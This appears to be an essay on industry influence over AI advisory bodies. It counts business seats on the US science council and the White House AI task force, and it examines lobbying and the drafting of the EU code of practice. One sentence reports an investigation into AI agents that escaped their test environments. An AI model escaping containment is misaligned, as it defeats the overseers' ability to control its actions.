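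An auditor should not rely on job titles. For example, *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) describes Sergey Brin as a former president of Alphabet, but he still sits on its board and owns a large stake in it. A rule that counts only current employees could therefore miss one of the biggest financial interests on the council.

The nuclear companies also have customers in AI. Google and Nvidia have invested in Commonwealth Fusion Systems, whose chief executive is on the council, and Google has agreed to buy power from it. Meta reached an agreement with Oklo, the other nuclear company, in January 2026. Counting these ties, ten of the 13 members have a stake in the growth of AI. The only university scientist, physicist John Martinis, used to lead quantum hardware work at Google and has co-founded a quantum computing company.

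Earlier councils had many more academics. Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist* counted 19 academics among Biden's 28 members and seven among 13 in Trump's first term, excluding the chairs. Taylor counted eight out of 15 on the first Trump council because he included everyone who served. Either way, academics made up more than half of the first Trump council and 8% of the new one.

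The roles of business members have changed as well. According to Taylor, only two of the seven industry members in Trump's first term were chief executives, and the other five ran research or technology departments. A head of research can sometimes give a technical opinion that the company has not approved, whereas a chief executive decides the company's position.

The council could still become more varied, because the president can probably add nine members. Scientific American and Nextgov both reported 11, but the White House's executive order, *President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, sets a maximum of 24 members and counts the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and his AI adviser, David Sacks, among them. If all nine new members were academics, the council would have ten academics, and the 12 business members would still make up half of it. Sacks, who co-chairs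 the council with Kratsios, is also a venture capitalist.

Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, was not surprised by the appointments. He told Scientific American that the council's membership has historically reflected each president's priorities, which in this case include AI, quantum technology and nuclear fusion. These priorities may explain the choice of members, but they do not make the members' advice on AI more independent.

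Subcommittees carry out most of the council's work, and staff at a federally funded research centre largely prepare its reports, so an auditor should ask who instructs the staff and who can request changes. Members of Congress had already written to Kratsios and Sacks in February about transparency on the council (Rep. Foushee's office, 2026).

### The White House task force

In October 2026 President Trump set up a task force on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its four leaders are all government officials: Clayton, who chairs it; Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury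 Secretary Scott Bessent, and none of the six works for a company.

| | Homeland Security board, April 2024 | Science council, March 2026 | White House task force, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members counted | 22 | 13, without the co-chairs | 6 |
| From companies | 13 (59%) | 12 (92%) | 0 |
| With a direct business stake in AI models, chips, software or computing | 10 (45%) | 8 (62%) | 0 |
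| Most seats for one company | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| University scientists | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Civil society groups | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent open-source maintainers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The task force has no company members, so it is the least exposed to industry on a seat count, but the third step gives a different impression. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, and commissioned a report on AI risk from the science council. That council drew 12 of its first 13 members from business. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and model control and accountability, all of which could affect the release of open weights.

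Biosecurity is an especially awkward topic for the council. One of the main arguments for restricting open models is that they could help someone make a biological weapon. But when the White House named the council in March, Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained that it included no biologists. The council's staff can consult biologists, but its members would have difficulty telling whether the staff had chosen the right ones.

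Companies also helped to set the agenda before the task force existed. In September the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Clayton said the task force's first meeting had built on the accord, and he will help to run a working group on it (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord is one page long and has no penalties or timetable. Its signatories included Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

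Other evidence points away from capture. Ferguson's commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped their test environments. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents, and Michael is building a system for laboratories to report them. The task force has until mid-February 2027, 120 days from its first meeting, so it is too early to compare its advice with anyone's earlier position.

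Kupor, one of the officials commissioning the report, also used to work with Andreessen, one of the people responsible for it. Before joining the government, Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which Andreessen co-founded. This connection is worth publishing, but people with long careers in technology often know one another, and having worked together does not show that either man would shape the report to suit the firm.

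Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. He did not list open-source developers. The task force would still consult a large developer such as Meta as an AI company, but a volunteer would have to persuade it that maintainers count as a public interest group.

### Whether investors in open models can represent open source

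The two councils lean in opposite directions on open models. The Homeland Security board included OpenAI and Anthropic but not Meta. The science council includes Meta, Nvidia and Andreessen, all of whom have defended open models, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. Someone who cared only about preventing restrictions on open weights might strongly prefer the science council.

These members have a reasonable claim to speak for open source on that one question. Meta has released some of the most widely used open-weight models, and Andreessen Horowitz has given grants to independent developers of open-source AI software. Volunteers would also lose if a government banned downloads, and a billionaire with access to the president can probably do more to prevent a ban than a maintainer officials have never heard of.

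The claim is much weaker on other questions. Meta and many free-software developers criticised the Open Source Initiative's definition for opposite reasons, and they might also disagree about compulsory tests. Investors may want an open model to attract users quickly and then start charging them, which would harm people who had built software on it. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in both Mistral, which releases open weights, and OpenAI.

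A company's position on open source can also change. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open source. If Meta stopped releasing weights altogether, its shareholders might approve and Zuckerberg would keep his seat, leaving the open-source community with a representative who no longer shared its interest. Maintainers did not choose him and cannot replace him.

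A council can check whether a member represents open source by looking at which side the member took when their company and independent maintainers disagreed. If the member has never sided with the maintainers, the seat should be counted as industry, even if the member sincerely supports open models. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, goes further and argues that the industry's rival camps lead to the same future. That overlooks a difference, since anyone can keep using weights that a company has already released. But Scott is right that replacing closed-model executives with open-model executives leaves the same kind of people in charge.

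### Influence that a seat count misses

Agenda-setting was only one of the channels of influence that experts on US AI policy described to Wei and colleagues for their 2024 study:

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it | What an auditor could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 of 17 | Who proposed each topic, and which proposals the council dropped |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 | Lobbying reports and officials' diaries |
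| Academic capture | 10 | Research grants, joint appointments and donated computing |
| Information management | 9 | Requests for data that companies refused |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Whether officials question famous members as closely as others |
| Media capture | 7 | Funding and access that companies give to journalists |

A count of seats would show almost none of this influence. For example, famous chief executives on a board may be hard to contradict because of their status, even if they hold a minority of the votes, and the officials who recruited them have a reason to keep them happy. Meeting minutes rarely record when someone decides not to object.

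The study's seventeen interviews can help identify how influence might work, but they can't measure how often it succeeds. Many experts may have mentioned a channel simply because it is easier to see than others. The study also covered US policy as a whole, so an auditor should treat its channels as places to look, not as findings about any particular council. Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, stronger ethics and transparency rules, and better access for civil society.

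*Law Proofing the Future* emphasises that officials rely on companies for knowledge they know they lack. More expertise inside government would address this reliance. An official who can read a technical evaluation can also more easily notice what a company has left out.

Some writers think fears of capture by technology companies are exaggerated. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that such companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and have more often exploited existing rules. It points out that AI also threatens the interests of schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies, which could try to steer a regulator too. An auditor should therefore count every organised interest, though none of these other groups had enough seats to matter on the three US bodies described here.

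Corporate lobbying outside advisory bodies is growing. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in US politics, counted 648 companies that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before. In Europe, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl estimated in 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year lobbying EU institutions, about a third more than in 2023. Some of this spending may be wasted, but no volunteer project could match it.

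### Business access to EU expert groups

Researchers have counted seats in Europe for much longer, and their results depend heavily on whom they include. Åse Gornitzka and Ulf Sverdrup, political scientists in Norway, built a database of more than 1,200 European Commission expert groups in the 2000s. They found that national officials took part most often. When all participants are counted, business looks like one interest among many.

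Campaigners leave government officials out of the count. In *A Year of Broken Promises* (2013), ALTER-EU examined groups that the Commission had created since promising reforms a year earlier. Corporate interests had more seats than all other non-government interests combined, and in groups run by the Commission's tax department they had nearly 80% of the non-government seats. ALTER-EU was campaigning for stricter rules and chose categories that suited its argument, but leaving out officials is reasonable when the question is which outside interests the Commission hears from.

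In a more recent count, *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the 143 members of the European committee writing technical standards for the AI Act worked for companies or consultancies. The committee isn't an expert group, but its work may matter more, since a company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Consultants are hard to classify because they may have clients on several sides, and counting them separately would lower the share for companies.

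These studies establish who took part, but they cannot show whether a group with fewer companies would have given different advice. To test that, a researcher would need to compare similar groups with different memberships, or study a rule change that altered the membership of some groups but not others.

### The dispute over the EU code of practice

The drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a better case for the later steps of an audit, because companies had no seats to count. The code explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere. They published three drafts before the final version.

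In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the companies had better access than everyone else. Model developers attended separate workshops with the chairs. Other participants contributed mainly through written comments and very large online meetings, where they could vote for one another's questions on a web page. The two groups argued that this unequal access helped the companies weaken the text.

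The European Commission had announced the separate workshops at the start. It explained that the code was mainly addressed to model developers, and that it would share minutes of the workshops with the other participants. It maintained that everyone had been able to contribute to the drafting. Article 56 of the AI Act also treats the two sides differently. It allows the Commission's AI Office to invite all developers of general-purpose models to help draw up codes, while civil society organisations, academics and others "may support the process".

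Both accounts can be true. The law allowed the workshops, and asking developers whether a proposed test was possible made practical sense. But a company in a workshop could hear the chairs' doubts and answer them immediately, which written comments don't allow. A civil society group could only read the minutes afterwards and guess which argument had persuaded the chairs. The Commission could have kept the workshops and added similar ones for civil society and for small open-model developers.

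The drafts provide some evidence for the complaint. The second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers of the most advanced models had to assess. The third moved it to a list of risks for them to consider, which was closer to what companies wanted. The change also had a legal argument behind it, since the AI Act defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate. To tell which reason mattered, an auditor would need to know what the chairs heard in the workshops between the two drafts.

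Companies did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the final code, saying it went beyond the AI Act, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of it. The three signatories that sold mainly closed models may have found the code easier to follow than Meta did, but Mistral also releases open weights, so whether a company releases open weights does not fully explain whether it signed.
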